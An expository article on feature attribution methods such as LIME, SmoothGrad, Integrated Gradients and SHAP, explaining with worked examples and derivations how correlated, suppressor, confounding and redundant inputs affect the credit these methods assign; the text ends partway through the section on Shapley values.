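# Feature attribution with LIME and SmoothGrad, and the credit given to correlated inputs

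## What an attribution score can mean when inputs are correlated

Feature attribution methods are used in machine learning to explain a trained model's prediction for a particular input. The model is a function that takes a list of features, x1, x2 and so on, and returns a prediction f(x) of a target y. A feature is one input variable, such as a table column, a pixel or a word, and the target is the quantity or label that the model learned to predict from past examples. In a model that predicts whether a patient in intensive care will survive, the features might include age and existing illnesses. An attribution method takes the model and one patient's record and gives each feature an attribution score, a number for its part in that prediction. Two of the best-known methods are LIME, which fits a simple model to the predictions around one input, and SmoothGrad, which averages the model's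 sensitivity to each feature over noisy copies of the input.

Many people act on attribution scores. Developers use them to find faults in models. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) recounts a well-known case in which a map of scores for photographs of horses highlighted a photographer's watermark. In medicine, *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a radiologist who would trust a cancer diagnosis if the highlighted patch were tissue that the radiologist also found suspicious. Scientists hope that the scores will point to unknown associations, for instance between genes and a disease. In finance, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, found that 81% of those using AI used some method of explanation. The most common were general rankings of feature importance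 (72%) and Shapley values (64%), which divide a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, notes that people also use attributions to contest adverse decisions, audit fairness and satisfy disclosure rules.

### Three questions about one number

Suppose an insurer tells a driver that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, the type of vehicle 30% and location 20%. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, repeat this example from an association of insurance supervisors as a way to explain a price to a customer. The driver could take the 40% to mean that the insurer's formula would have given a different price if the driving-history field had held another value, that people with such a history make more claims, or that driving more carefully from now on would lead to fewer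 claims.

These are different statements, and each can be true while the others are false.

A model uses a feature if, for at least some inputs, changing that feature while holding all the others fixed changes the output f(x). This is a property of the function alone, so anyone with access to the model could determine whether it holds without seeing the data.

A feature is informative if it is statistically associated with the target y, so that knowing the feature improves a guess at y. This is a property of the data and does not depend on any trained model.

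Neither the model's function nor the data is enough, in general, to tell whether changing a feature in the world would change the target, because different causes can produce the same associations. For example, a model that predicts diabetes might use a blood glucose reading, which is informative. But a patient who lowered the reading on the morning of the test would change the model's output and still have diabetes.

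The appropriate kind of score depends on what the user wants to know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a rejected loan applicant with a cancer biologist. The applicant wants to know which entries on the form would change the output of the bank's model, so the scores should be true to the model. The biologist has trained a model on gene activity in leukaemia patients and wants to know which genes are associated with the response to a drug. She doesn't much care about that particular model, since many others would have fitted equally well, so the scores should be true to the data.

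That division seems right but incomplete. Haufe and colleagues think even an audit needs more than attributions that are true to the model. A regulator who finds that a hiring model puts weight on an applicant's sex still doesn't know whether the model uses a link between sex and job performance or subtracts the effect of sex from some other feature. The loan applicant has a similar problem. A higher salary on the form may change the bank's decision, but the applicant can't learn from the model alone whether a higher salary would make default less likely.

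### Used and informative come apart

Two features are correlated when their values vary together, so that one helps to predict the other. The correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, measures only the linear part of this relationship. If no two features are correlated, the best-fitting linear model gives a feature a non-zero weight exactly when that feature is correlated with the target, so a reader can treat the features the model uses as the informative ones. When features are correlated with each other, a feature can get a non-zero weight without being correlated with the target, or get zero weight despite being correlated with it.

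A medical example can show all four combinations. Haufe and colleagues suggest a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age, although normal blood pressure depends on age. Suppose the disease raises blood pressure and occurs equally often at every age. (If high blood pressure caused the disease instead, older people would have it more often, and age would be informative.) The patient's file also contains a second blood pressure reading from the other arm, which the model ignores, and a record number.

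| | Informative about the disease | Uninformative about the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the model | Blood pressure | Age, as a correction to blood pressure |
| Unused by the model | The reading from the other arm | The last digit of the record number |

Suppose that age alone doesn't help predict who is ill, but healthy blood pressure averages 115 at age thirty and 135 at seventy. A good model still has to take age into account, because a reading of 140 is 25 points above the healthy average for a thirty-year-old and only 5 points above it for a seventy-year-old.

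Real data can produce a case like the ignored reading from the other arm. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model to American health records to predict five-year mortality from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. They left out body mass index, which for a linear model is the same as giving it a weight of zero. One way of computing Shapley values still gave body mass index credit, because it is correlated with the features the model uses. That credit is a mistake if the question is what the model computes, but Chen and colleagues point out that it could be a useful warning to someone who worries that a model has reconstructed a sensitive feature its developers deliberately excluded.

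### Suppressors

Age in the example above is a suppressor, a feature that is independent of the target but helps prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, note that older statistical works give partly contradictory definitions of the term. Their own definition is wider than the one used here because it includes some informative features.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, give a two-variable case in which the cancelling is perfect. Let the signal z be either −1 or 1, and let the target be the signal itself, y = z. An instrument records the signal with noise η on top of it. A second instrument picks up only the noise:

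x1 = z + η

x2 = η

The noise is independent of the signal, so x2 alone predicts y no better than a coin toss. Alone, x1 does better, but the noise blurs it. Together they are perfect:

f(x) = x1 − x2 = (z + η) − η = z

If the signal is 1 and the noise is −3, instrument x1 reads their sum, −2, and instrument x2 reads only the noise, −3. The model recovers the signal by subtracting x2 from x1, so its weights are 1 and −1. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) observe in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* that anyone who judges importance by the size of the weights will conclude that the two features matter equally, although all the information about the target is in x1. In their clinical example, a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one region of the brain may do best if it also reads a noise probe from an unaffected region, and a map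 of scores may then mark both regions.

By the definition above, this model "uses" x2, because raising x2 by one while holding x1 fixed lowers the output by one. Haufe and colleagues question this way of talking. The output equals z, so across the whole dataset it is independent of x2. Increasing the noise at its source would raise x1 and x2 together and leave the output unchanged. Seeing an effect of x2 requires editing it while leaving x1 alone, which creates an unrealistic combination of values that the data practically never contain. (In this example x1 − x2 is always −1 or 1, and editing x2 from −3 to −2 when x1 is −2 makes it 0.) Both descriptions are correct, but one concerns a change to the numbers the model receives and the other a change to the world that produces them.

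A suppressor can also mislead someone who reads only the sign of a score. Martin and Haufe imagine a patient who eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions. The glucose reading G depends on the carbohydrates in the breakfast, C, and on whether the patient has diabetes (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0):

G = 85 + 0.4 · C + 40 · Y + noise

The noise has a standard deviation of 10, and 15% of patients have diabetes. After a breakfast with 20 units of carbohydrate, the average glucose reading is 93 for healthy patients and 133 for diabetic patients, so a patient with a reading of 130 has a probability of diabetes above 99%. After a breakfast with 100 units, the averages are 125 and 165, and the same reading gives a probability below 0.1%. The larger breakfast explains more of the reading, which makes diabetes less likely. The Shapley values that Martin and Haufe computed for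 this example therefore count a large breakfast as evidence against diabetes. This is correct as a step in the calculation, but it would be absurd to take it as advice to eat a larger breakfast. Telling these two interpretations apart requires already knowing that food raises glucose, and Martin and Haufe argue that no method can in general recover this knowledge from observations alone.

Wilming and colleagues tentatively define a feature as important only if it is associated with the target. This excludes suppressors, but it also excludes some features that clearly matter. For example, a staircase lamp may have a switch at each end and be on whenever the two switches are in different positions. If each switch is up half the time, independently of the other, then knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you predict whether the lamp is on, but knowing both lets you predict it with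 certainty. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use this pattern, known as XOR, in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* to show that a feature can be informative only jointly with another. The switches are not suppressors, since there is no noise to cancel, and flipping either one turns the lamp on or off. Martin and Haufe accept that looking at features one at a time is not enough.

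### Confounders and redundant features

A confounder influences both a feature and the target, so the feature helps predict the target without causing it. Suppose one hospital treats sicker patients than its neighbours and prints its own marker in the corner of every X-ray. The hospital influences both the marker and the chance of disease, but removing the marker would not change whether a patient is ill. A model can still predict disease from the marker, and may do so very well on images from these hospitals but not on images from elsewhere.

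The same object can predict the label because of a confounder in one dataset and be a suppressor in another. If a watermark appears mostly on pictures of dogs, it is informative, and a model that relies on it will do worse once the watermark is gone. If it appears equally often on dogs and cats, it is uninformative, but Clark and colleagues point out that where it covers part of the animal, an optimal model may still need to detect it in order to remove it from the picture. An engineer who sees high attribution scores on the watermark can't tell from them which case applies. In the first case the model should stop using the watermark, but in the second that might make the model worse.

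Redundant features carry largely the same information, so a model can rely on either. Ewald and colleagues give a simple example in which the target equals x1, and x2 is x1 plus a little noise. x2 predicts the target well on its own but adds nothing once x1 is known, so calling it "informative" is ambiguous. A doctor with a panel of biomarkers may want to know which ones are associated with the disease, which are necessary for the best prediction, or whether a cheaper set could replace a particular one. According to Ewald and colleagues, no single importance score can answer more than one of these questions.

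If the copy is exact, the difficulty gets worse, because the model itself is no longer unique. Any two weights on the features that add up to 1 give the same predictions, whether they are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, a half and a half, or 3 and −2. Which pair training produces depends on the fitting method and sometimes on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model with two overlapping features, annual income and the ratio of debt to income, whose correlation in lending data typically has a size of about 0.7 to 0.85. If the model is trained twenty times with only the random seed changed, Shapley values can put income first in about half the models and the debt ratio first in the others. The values may be correct for each model, but the main reason given to a refused applicant can then depend on the seed.

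### The separate charges

Critics often say that attribution scores follow correlations in the data instead of what the model uses. That complaint runs together at least four charges, and evidence for one of them need not count for the others:

- Methods give credit to features that the model does not use. This is an error about the function, even if the feature happens to be informative.
- Methods give credit to features that the model uses but that are uninformative, such as x2 in the case of x1 − x2. The score may describe the function correctly, and the trouble starts when somebody reads it as a fact about the target.
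- Methods divide credit among redundant features arbitrarily, so that a new random seed can reverse the order although the predictions hardly change.
- Maps of scores for images follow visible structure, such as sharp edges, whatever the model learned. Clark and colleagues make this charge after finding that a watermark attracted high scores even in models whose training images had contained none. A map that behaved this way throughout would answer none of the three questions.

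## How LIME, SmoothGrad and related methods compute their scores

Any of these four criticisms could apply to one attribution method but not another, because the methods compute their scores differently. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model. SmoothGrad and related methods need gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to each feature, so they work only on models with useful gradients, such as neural networks.

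### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. A complicated model may behave almost like a linear one close to a single input. LIME therefore fits a linear surrogate model to the original model's outputs around that input and reports the surrogate's weights as attribution scores. For a text or an image the procedure has six steps:

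1. Rewrite the input as a list of ones, one for each part that a person would recognise. In a text the parts are words. In an image they are superpixels, patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours.
2. Make perturbations by changing some of the ones to zeros at random. A zero means that the part is absent.
3. Turn each list back into a real input, such as a text with missing words or a photograph with greyed-out patches, and run the model on it.
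4. Give each perturbation z a proximity weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input x and σ sets how fast the weight falls off.
5. Select at most K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero.
6. Fit a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, using only the selected parts.

The surrogate g that LIME is after is the one that minimises

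L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), with L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the model's output on a perturbation, z′ is the matching list of ones and zeros, and g(z′) is the surrogate's estimate of that output. The term Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. Ribeiro and colleagues made it infinite for any surrogate with more than K non-zero weights, which puts a hard limit on the length of the explanation. Finding the exact minimum under that limit is intractable, so steps 5 and 6 approximate it.

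The LIME paper gives the example of a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belong to the atheism class, so the word is informative within that collection. That pattern doesn't hold in other writing, and a classifier trained on the same collection reached only 57.3% accuracy on web pages about the two subjects.

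Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose workings they could inspect. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on product reviews so that each prediction depended on at most ten words, and LIME recovered over 90% of the words the models used. This is good evidence that LIME finds used features in simple text models, but weaker evidence about false credit, because the measure doesn't fall when an explanation also lists words the model ignores.

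The simplified representation limits what LIME can express. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a list of present and absent patches won't show that reason. If the model is strongly nonlinear even near the input, no linear surrogate will fit well. The LIME package reports the R² of the fit, the share of variation in the outputs that the surrogate reproduces, which gives the user some warning of a poor fit.

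### What the LIME package does by default

The LIME Python package differs from the 2016 paper in several ways. According to its documentation, it selects features by adding them one at a time if the user asks for six or fewer. Otherwise it fits all of them and keeps those with the largest product of weight and value. The final fit is a ridge regression, which keeps the weights small by adding a penalty of λ times the sum of their squares. The package uses scikit-learn's default, λ = 1. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, found that this penalty makes virtually no difference with LIME's default of 5,000 perturbations for tables.

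For tabular data, the package cuts each numerical column at its training quartiles into four bins. An age of 34 might become "age between 28 and 37". To make a perturbed row, the package draws a bin for each column and then a value within that bin. The value comes from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the training values in the bin, cut off at the bin's edges. The simplified feature is 1 if the new value lies in the same bin as the original and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore for the condition "age between 28 and 37", not for age in general.

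The LIME source code samples each column independently from that column's own bin frequencies. Two features may be highly correlated in the training data, but "there is no trace of it in the resulting sampling", as Garreau and von Luxburg put it. In a table with columns for age and years of work experience, LIME will run the model on twenty-year-olds with forty years of experience. With binning switched off, the package still draws each numerical feature separately, from a normal distribution. By default, it centres that distribution on the column's mean rather than on the value in the row being explained.

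The proximity weights keep the explanation only loosely local. For a table with d columns, a perturbed row that falls in a different bin from the original in m columns gets the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)). The source code sets the width ν to 0.75·√d. (Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75·d), which is slightly wider.) On average, a perturbed row changes bin in three quarters of its columns, and such a row still has a weight of e^(−2/3), or about 0.51, compared with 1 for the original row.

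LIME handles images similarly. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) describe the defaults in *What does LIME really see in images?* The quickshift algorithm divides the picture into superpixels, and each of 1,000 perturbed images keeps each superpixel with probability one half. The package fills each dropped superpixel with its mean colour, whereas the 2016 paper used grey. For each perturbed image, a list records kept superpixels as ones and dropped superpixels as zeros. The image's weight depends on the cosine distance between this list and a list of all ones, with a kernel width of 0.25. An image with half its superpixels dropped gets a weight of about 0.50. LIME then fits a ridge regression, and the user typically sees the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

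When LIME switches off a superpixel by filling it with its mean colour, a superpixel of perfectly even colour doesn't change. LIME therefore gives it a score of about zero, however much the model depends on it.

### Gradients and baselines

The gradient method is much simpler. It gives feature i the partial derivative ∂f/∂xi, the rate at which the output changes when xi changes by a tiny amount and the other features stay fixed. In a linear model, this is the feature's weight. For an image classifier, f is usually the score of one class, and the gradient gives every pixel a number. Researchers display these numbers as a map.

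In the linear model f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2, the slopes are w1 and w2, but the features' contributions are the products w1·x1 and w2·x2, which add up to the prediction. Practitioners regularly inspect such products to find errors. Gradient times input extends this to non-linear models by giving feature i the score xi · ∂f/∂xi. Any feature with the value zero then gets a score of zero. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black is coded as 0, the map for a black ball on a white background cannot highlight the ball. They also warn that the multiplication can copy an edge from the picture into the map when the gradient itself has no edge there, so the map can follow visible structure instead of what the model learned.

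Both scores fail where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single feature:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, even though only x could have raised the output.

Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up the slopes along a straight line that starts from a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features:

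IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half. The average slope is one half, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to this change, f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, the integral takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

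For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black baseline. A black pixel then matches its baseline and gets a score of zero, so the problem with the black ball remains. The straight line from baseline to input is also a choice. For the function min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), x1 is smaller all along the line, so Integrated Gradients gives x1 all the credit. Shapley values, which switch the features from baseline to input one at a time and average over both orders, give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer. They argued for the straight line as the only path that always treats symmetric features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness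 claims. They prove uniqueness under four other sets of axioms, but none of these arguments helps a user pick the baseline.

Garreau and Mardaoui found that for smooth models, LIME's score for a superpixel in an image is similar to the sum of the Integrated Gradients scores of its pixels.

### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues wanted to reduce the speckle in gradient maps of photographs, where bright pixels are scattered seemingly at random and only roughly match the object that the network recognised. They suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the image. To check, they took an image and a copy with too little added noise for a person to notice, and tracked the gradient at one pixel as they moved gradually from the first image to the second. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient changed considerably.

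If slopes are this erratic, a local average should be more meaningful than the slope at one point. SmoothGrad computes the average from n noisy copies of the input:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) · Σ ∇f(x + δ)

∇f is the list of partial derivatives, and each δ is a new sample of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for every pixel. Smilkov and colleagues found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps for their main network, although the ideal level varied from image to image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies.

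The SmoothGrad paper compares saliency maps by eye. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps looked more coherent than those of the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, but the paper acknowledges that there was no ground truth to measure against. It also allows that the speckle in unsmoothed maps might accurately reflect how the network classifies, in which case smoothing would remove information about the model. Smoothing therefore makes a map easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate.

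*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) argues that SmoothGrad doesn't smooth the gradient, but adds a series of terms with higher derivatives to it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, repeats this conclusion. The expansion is right for smooth functions, but the contrast with smoothing seems mistaken. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise is smoothing, and the higher derivatives appear when that average is written as a Taylor series. They make SmoothGrad's score depend on the function's curvature and the noise level. The review also describes VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradients over the noisy copies instead of their mean.

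Smoothing does little to correct the zero gradient in flat regions. For the function above at x = 2, noise with σ = 0.5 moves the input into the sloping part, below x = 1, only about 2% of the time. SmoothGrad's score is then about 0.02, even though the feature is responsible for the entire output.

### When SmoothGrad and LIME agree

It is not obvious that a method based on slopes and a method based only on outputs should have much in common. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME have the same expected output. Their simplified version is C-LIME, for continuous LIME. Both methods draw perturbations a from a Gaussian distribution centred on the input x, with a covariance matrix S that records how much noise each feature gets and how the noise in different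 features varies together. In expectation,

SmoothGrad(x) = C-LIME(x) = S⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

The last factor lists the covariance of each perturbed feature with the model's output. If every feature gets independent noise of variance σ², the score of feature i is cov(ai, f(a))/σ². These covariances are taken over artificial noise that the user chooses, and are not correlations in the data.

The proof computes each side separately. C-LIME looks for the weights w that minimise the expected squared difference between f(a) and a linear function of a. Setting the derivative to zero gives S·w = cov(a, f(a)), the standard formula for regression. For SmoothGrad the proof uses Stein's lemma, according to which cov(a, f(a)) = S · E[∇f(a)] when a is Gaussian, where E stands for the average over the noise. With one feature the lemma takes a few lines. The bell curve p(a) has the slope p′(a) = −(a − x)·p(a)/σ²,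 so

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x)·f(a)·p(a) da = −σ² ∫ f(a)·p′(a) da = σ² ∫ f′(a)·p(a) da

where the last step is integration by parts. Dividing by σ² leaves the average slope, which is SmoothGrad.

That step requires a function without jumps, which holds for ordinary neural networks but not for decision trees. For example, a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the input has zero slope everywhere else, so SmoothGrad gives 0, while C-LIME with σ = 1 finds a slope of about 0.40.

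A bigger restriction is how much of LIME the simplified version drops:

- the bins and the lists of ones and zeros, since C-LIME works with the original numerical values;
- the proximity weights, since every perturbation counts equally;
- feature selection and the ridge penalty;
- surrogates other than linear models, which the general form of LIME allows.

C-LIME also centres its perturbations on the input, which the package doesn't do for tables by default, so the theorem doesn't describe what most users of the package get. Agarwal and colleagues prove that between two nearby inputs, the expected scores of SmoothGrad and C-LIME can change by at most M/(2σ) times the distance, where M is the largest size of the gradient. More noise therefore gives a better guarantee of stability. For default LIME on tables, however, Garreau and von Luxburg show that the expected scores stay the same as long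 as the input stays in its bins, but can be completely different once it crosses a bin edge.

### One function, several answers

A small example shows how far apart the methods can be. Let the model be

f(x1, x2) = x1² · x2

and let the input be (1, 1), where the output is 1. The gradient is (2·x1·x2, x1²), which is (2, 1) here.

SmoothGrad averages these slopes over noise. The first average stays at 2 because the noise in x1 and x2 is independent and cancels out. The second is the average of (1 + δ)², which is 1 + σ². With σ = 0.5, the scores are 2 and 1.25. C-LIME gives the same scores using covariances. The output's covariance is 2σ² with a1 and (1 + σ²)·σ² with a2, and dividing by σ² gives 2 and 1 + σ². The two features score equally at σ = 1, and x2 scores higher with more noise, although neither the model nor the input has changed.

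Default LIME for tables needs training data. Suppose each column contains the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so that every value has its own bin. The formula that Garreau and von Luxburg derived then reduces to the weighted average output when the feature is in its original bin minus the weighted average output when it isn't. The proximity weights raise the share of rows in which a given column keeps its original value from 25% to 34%.

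The square of x1 is 1 in the original bin and averages (0 + 4 + 9)/3 = 4.33 in the others. The weighted average of x2 is 0.34 · 1 + 0.66 · 1.67 = 1.44, so the score of x1 is (1 − 4.33) · 1.44 = −4.80. The same calculation for x2 gives (1 − 1.67) · 3.19 = −2.13.

| Method | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
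| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| SmoothGrad or C-LIME, σ = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Default LIME for tables | −4.80 | −2.13 |

The minus signs are correct. The gradient shows that raising x1 slightly would raise the output. LIME's score is negative because 1 is a low value for this column and lowers the output compared with the other values x1 could have had. Someone who read the negative score as advice to lower x1 would change it in the wrong direction.

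LIME's scores would also be exactly the same whether the two columns were unrelated or identical in every training row. If they were identical, the only real rows would be (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and three quarters of the rows LIME bases its scores on would be combinations that never occur.

Such disagreement also occurs beyond toy functions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path and the distribution of the perturbations, and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions.

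### Where the data come in

All these methods depend on the training data indirectly, because the data shaped the model. Once the model is fixed, most of them make little or no further use of the data:

| Method | Direct use of the data distribution |
|---|---|
| Gradient | None |
| Gradient times input | None, unless the user has shifted the features so that zero means the average |
| Integrated Gradients | Only if the user takes the baseline from the data, for instance an average row |
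| SmoothGrad | Only if the user scales the noise to the spread of each feature |
| LIME for images | None, since the replacement colours come from the image itself |
| LIME for tables | Bin edges, frequencies, means and spreads, separately for each column |

Of these methods, only LIME for tables needs a dataset at its default settings. It uses each column separately, so its perturbations don't reflect correlations between features. SmoothGrad's perturbations don't either when the noise is independent. These methods also don't use the target, except that LIME has an optional binning method that can use the training labels. A feature's association with the target can therefore affect its score only through what the model learned or, with that option, through the placement of the bin edges.

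## Mathematical results on features the model does not use

The first of the four criticisms, that attribution methods give credit to features the model does not use, would be the most damaging if it were true in general. If a lender's model uses an applicant's income but not their postcode, and the two are correlated, a high score for the postcode could lead a regulator to think the model uses it. Whether a model uses a feature depends only on the function it computes, so much of this criticism can be answered mathematically, and the answer differs between methods.

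### SmoothGrad and other gradient methods

If a model does not use the feature xj, changing xj while holding the other features fixed never changes the output, so the partial derivative ∂f/∂xj is zero at every input. SmoothGrad averages this derivative over noisy copies of the input, so it also gives xj a score of zero, whatever the number of copies, the amount of noise, or the correlation between xj and the features the model uses. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients also give exactly zero, because both multiply a number by derivatives that are all zero.

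SmoothGrad still gives an unused feature a score of zero when the noise is correlated. Agarwal and colleagues proved their formula for SmoothGrad, S⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)), for any invertible covariance matrix S, so a user could draw noise with the same correlations as the data. Suppose the model is f(x) = x1, and the noise has variance 1 in both features and a correlation of 0.8. The output then has a covariance of 1 with a1 and 0.8 with a2, even though the model does not use the second feature. Multiplying by S⁻¹ removes the part that a2 shares with a1, so the scores are 1 and 0.

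The guarantee doesn't hold in reverse, because a feature the model uses can also score zero if the function is flat around that input. Training seldom sets all of a neural network's weights on a feature to exactly zero, so if a network receives the postcode, the postcode will usually have a slight effect on the output. The network then does use the postcode, and a small score for it is correct.

### LIME with its default settings

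Garreau and von Luxburg proved a similar result for LIME's default method for tabular data. For any model with bounded outputs, the expected score of a feature the model does not use is zero.

LIME's score compares the weighted average output of the perturbed rows inside and outside the feature's original bin. These averages are equal for a feature the model ignores, because LIME draws every column separately and the feature's bin therefore carries no information about the columns the model does read. Correlation in the training data therefore can't give the ignored feature false credit.

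A real run uses a finite number of perturbations, so an ignored feature's score will be a small random number rather than exactly zero. With 5,000 perturbations, the random error is typically a few per cent of the spread of the model's outputs. Garreau and von Luxburg checked this on a wine-quality model that they had built to ignore six features. Over 100 runs of LIME, the scores of those six scattered around zero. The noise can still matter when a user asks for the top five features of a model that uses only three, because two of the five will be features the model ignores.

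The proof assumes that LIME uses neither a penalty nor feature selection. With independent columns, adding a penalty would shrink the scores but leave an expected score of zero at zero.

A LIME score of zero, like a zero gradient, is not evidence that the model ignores a feature. For a linear model, the score is proportional to the feature's weight times the difference between the feature's average value in the bin containing the input and its average over all bins. If the feature's values are evenly spread and the input falls in the middle bin, that difference and the score are both about zero, however large the weight. Garreau and von Luxburg produced this effect in a linear model that used ten features, which had clear scores with four bins but lost nearly all of them with five.

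LIME can also give credit to a feature that makes no difference at the input in question. Suppose a model outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both in the top quarter of their columns, and 0 otherwise. At an input with x1 in the top quarter and x2 in the bottom quarter, the output is 0, and changing x1 alone would not alter it. But some of LIME's perturbed rows keep x1 in the top quarter and move x2 there too, so the model outputs 1 for them. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, x1 gets a score of about 0.22 under the default settings. This score would mislead someone who took LIME's "local" literally, though it isn't strictly false credit, since the model does use x1.

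### When correlated perturbations transfer credit

Drawing the columns separately gives LIME its guarantee but produces unrealistic inputs. An obvious fix is to draw perturbations that respect the correlations in the data, but this can break the guarantee, as a small constructed example shows.

Let the model again be f(x) = x1. Draw perturbations a1 and a2 with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and fit a linear surrogate model with a ridge penalty λ. The surrogate's weights minimise

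E[(a1 − w1·a1 − w2·a2)²] + λ·(w1² + w2²)

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

(1 + λ)·w1 + ρ·w2 = 1

ρ·w1 + (1 + λ)·w2 = ρ

and solving for the weight of the ignored feature gives

w2 = λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.5, the weights are w1 = 0.86/1.61, or about 0.53, and w2 = 0.40/1.61, or about 0.25. The feature the model ignores gets almost half as much credit as the only feature it uses. With independent perturbations, the weights would be 0.67 and 0.

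In the formula, w2 is zero if either λ or ρ is zero. When both are nonzero, some credit moves to a2 because the penalty grows with the square of each weight, so one large weight is penalized more than two moderate ones. When a2 is a good substitute for a1, the surrogate can reduce the penalty by spreading the weight across both inputs, with little loss of accuracy.

A penalty of 0.5 is much stronger than LIME's default, though. It applies here to the average squared error, whereas the package sums the errors over 5,000 perturbations, so the equivalent penalty in the package would be about 2,500. The default is 1, which would make w2 roughly 0.0004, too small to notice. The effect would be larger with far fewer perturbations or a very narrow proximity kernel, because the penalty would then have more weight relative to the errors.

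Bins are a more practical worry, because they can transfer credit even when the surrogate is fitted without a penalty. Suppose that two columns contain the values 0, 1 and 2, that each value has its own bin, and that the input is (2, 2). The model is still f(x) = x1. Let the perturbed rows be (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2), each equally often and with equal weight, instead of drawing the columns separately. The surrogate's inputs record only whether each feature is still 2, so x1 = 0 and x1 = 1 look the same in the first column. The second column helps to distinguish them, because among the rows where x1 is not 2, x2 is 2 only if x1 is 1. Ordinary least squares therefore gives x1 a weight of 9/7 and the ignored x2 a weight of 2/7, or about 0.29.

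Anyone who changes LIME's sampling to make the perturbations more realistic should therefore check whether ignored features start to get credit.

Grouping pixels causes a simpler problem for images. LIME computes one score for each superpixel and highlights the whole patch. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives an example in which an image classifier labels a photograph "terrapin", and LIME highlights the patches with the largest weights in the surrogate model. If a patch contains the edge of the shell and some of the ground next to it, and the classifier uses only the shell, the map will highlight the ground as well. The score may be correct for the patch but is wrong for many of its pixels. Smaller patches would reduce this error. Pixels that share a score will usually also be correlated.

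### Shapley values and what to do about missing features

The charge is true of one version of SHAP, a very popular method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each receives the resulting increase in earnings. Since this increase depends on the order in which they join, the rule averages over all possible orders. SHAP treats the features as the members and the prediction as the earnings. The scores then add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average output.

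A difficulty arises because a model needs a value for every feature, including those that have not yet "joined". SHAP averages the output over possible values of the missing features. There are two ways to choose these values:

- The interventional version draws the missing features from the data without regard to the features already known.
- The conditional version draws them from what the known features make likely.

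If the known feature is that a person is two metres tall, the interventional version fills in the weight of a random member of the population, while the conditional version fills in the weight of a random person who is two metres tall. Sarpong and Commey note that the two averages agree in general only if the features are independent.

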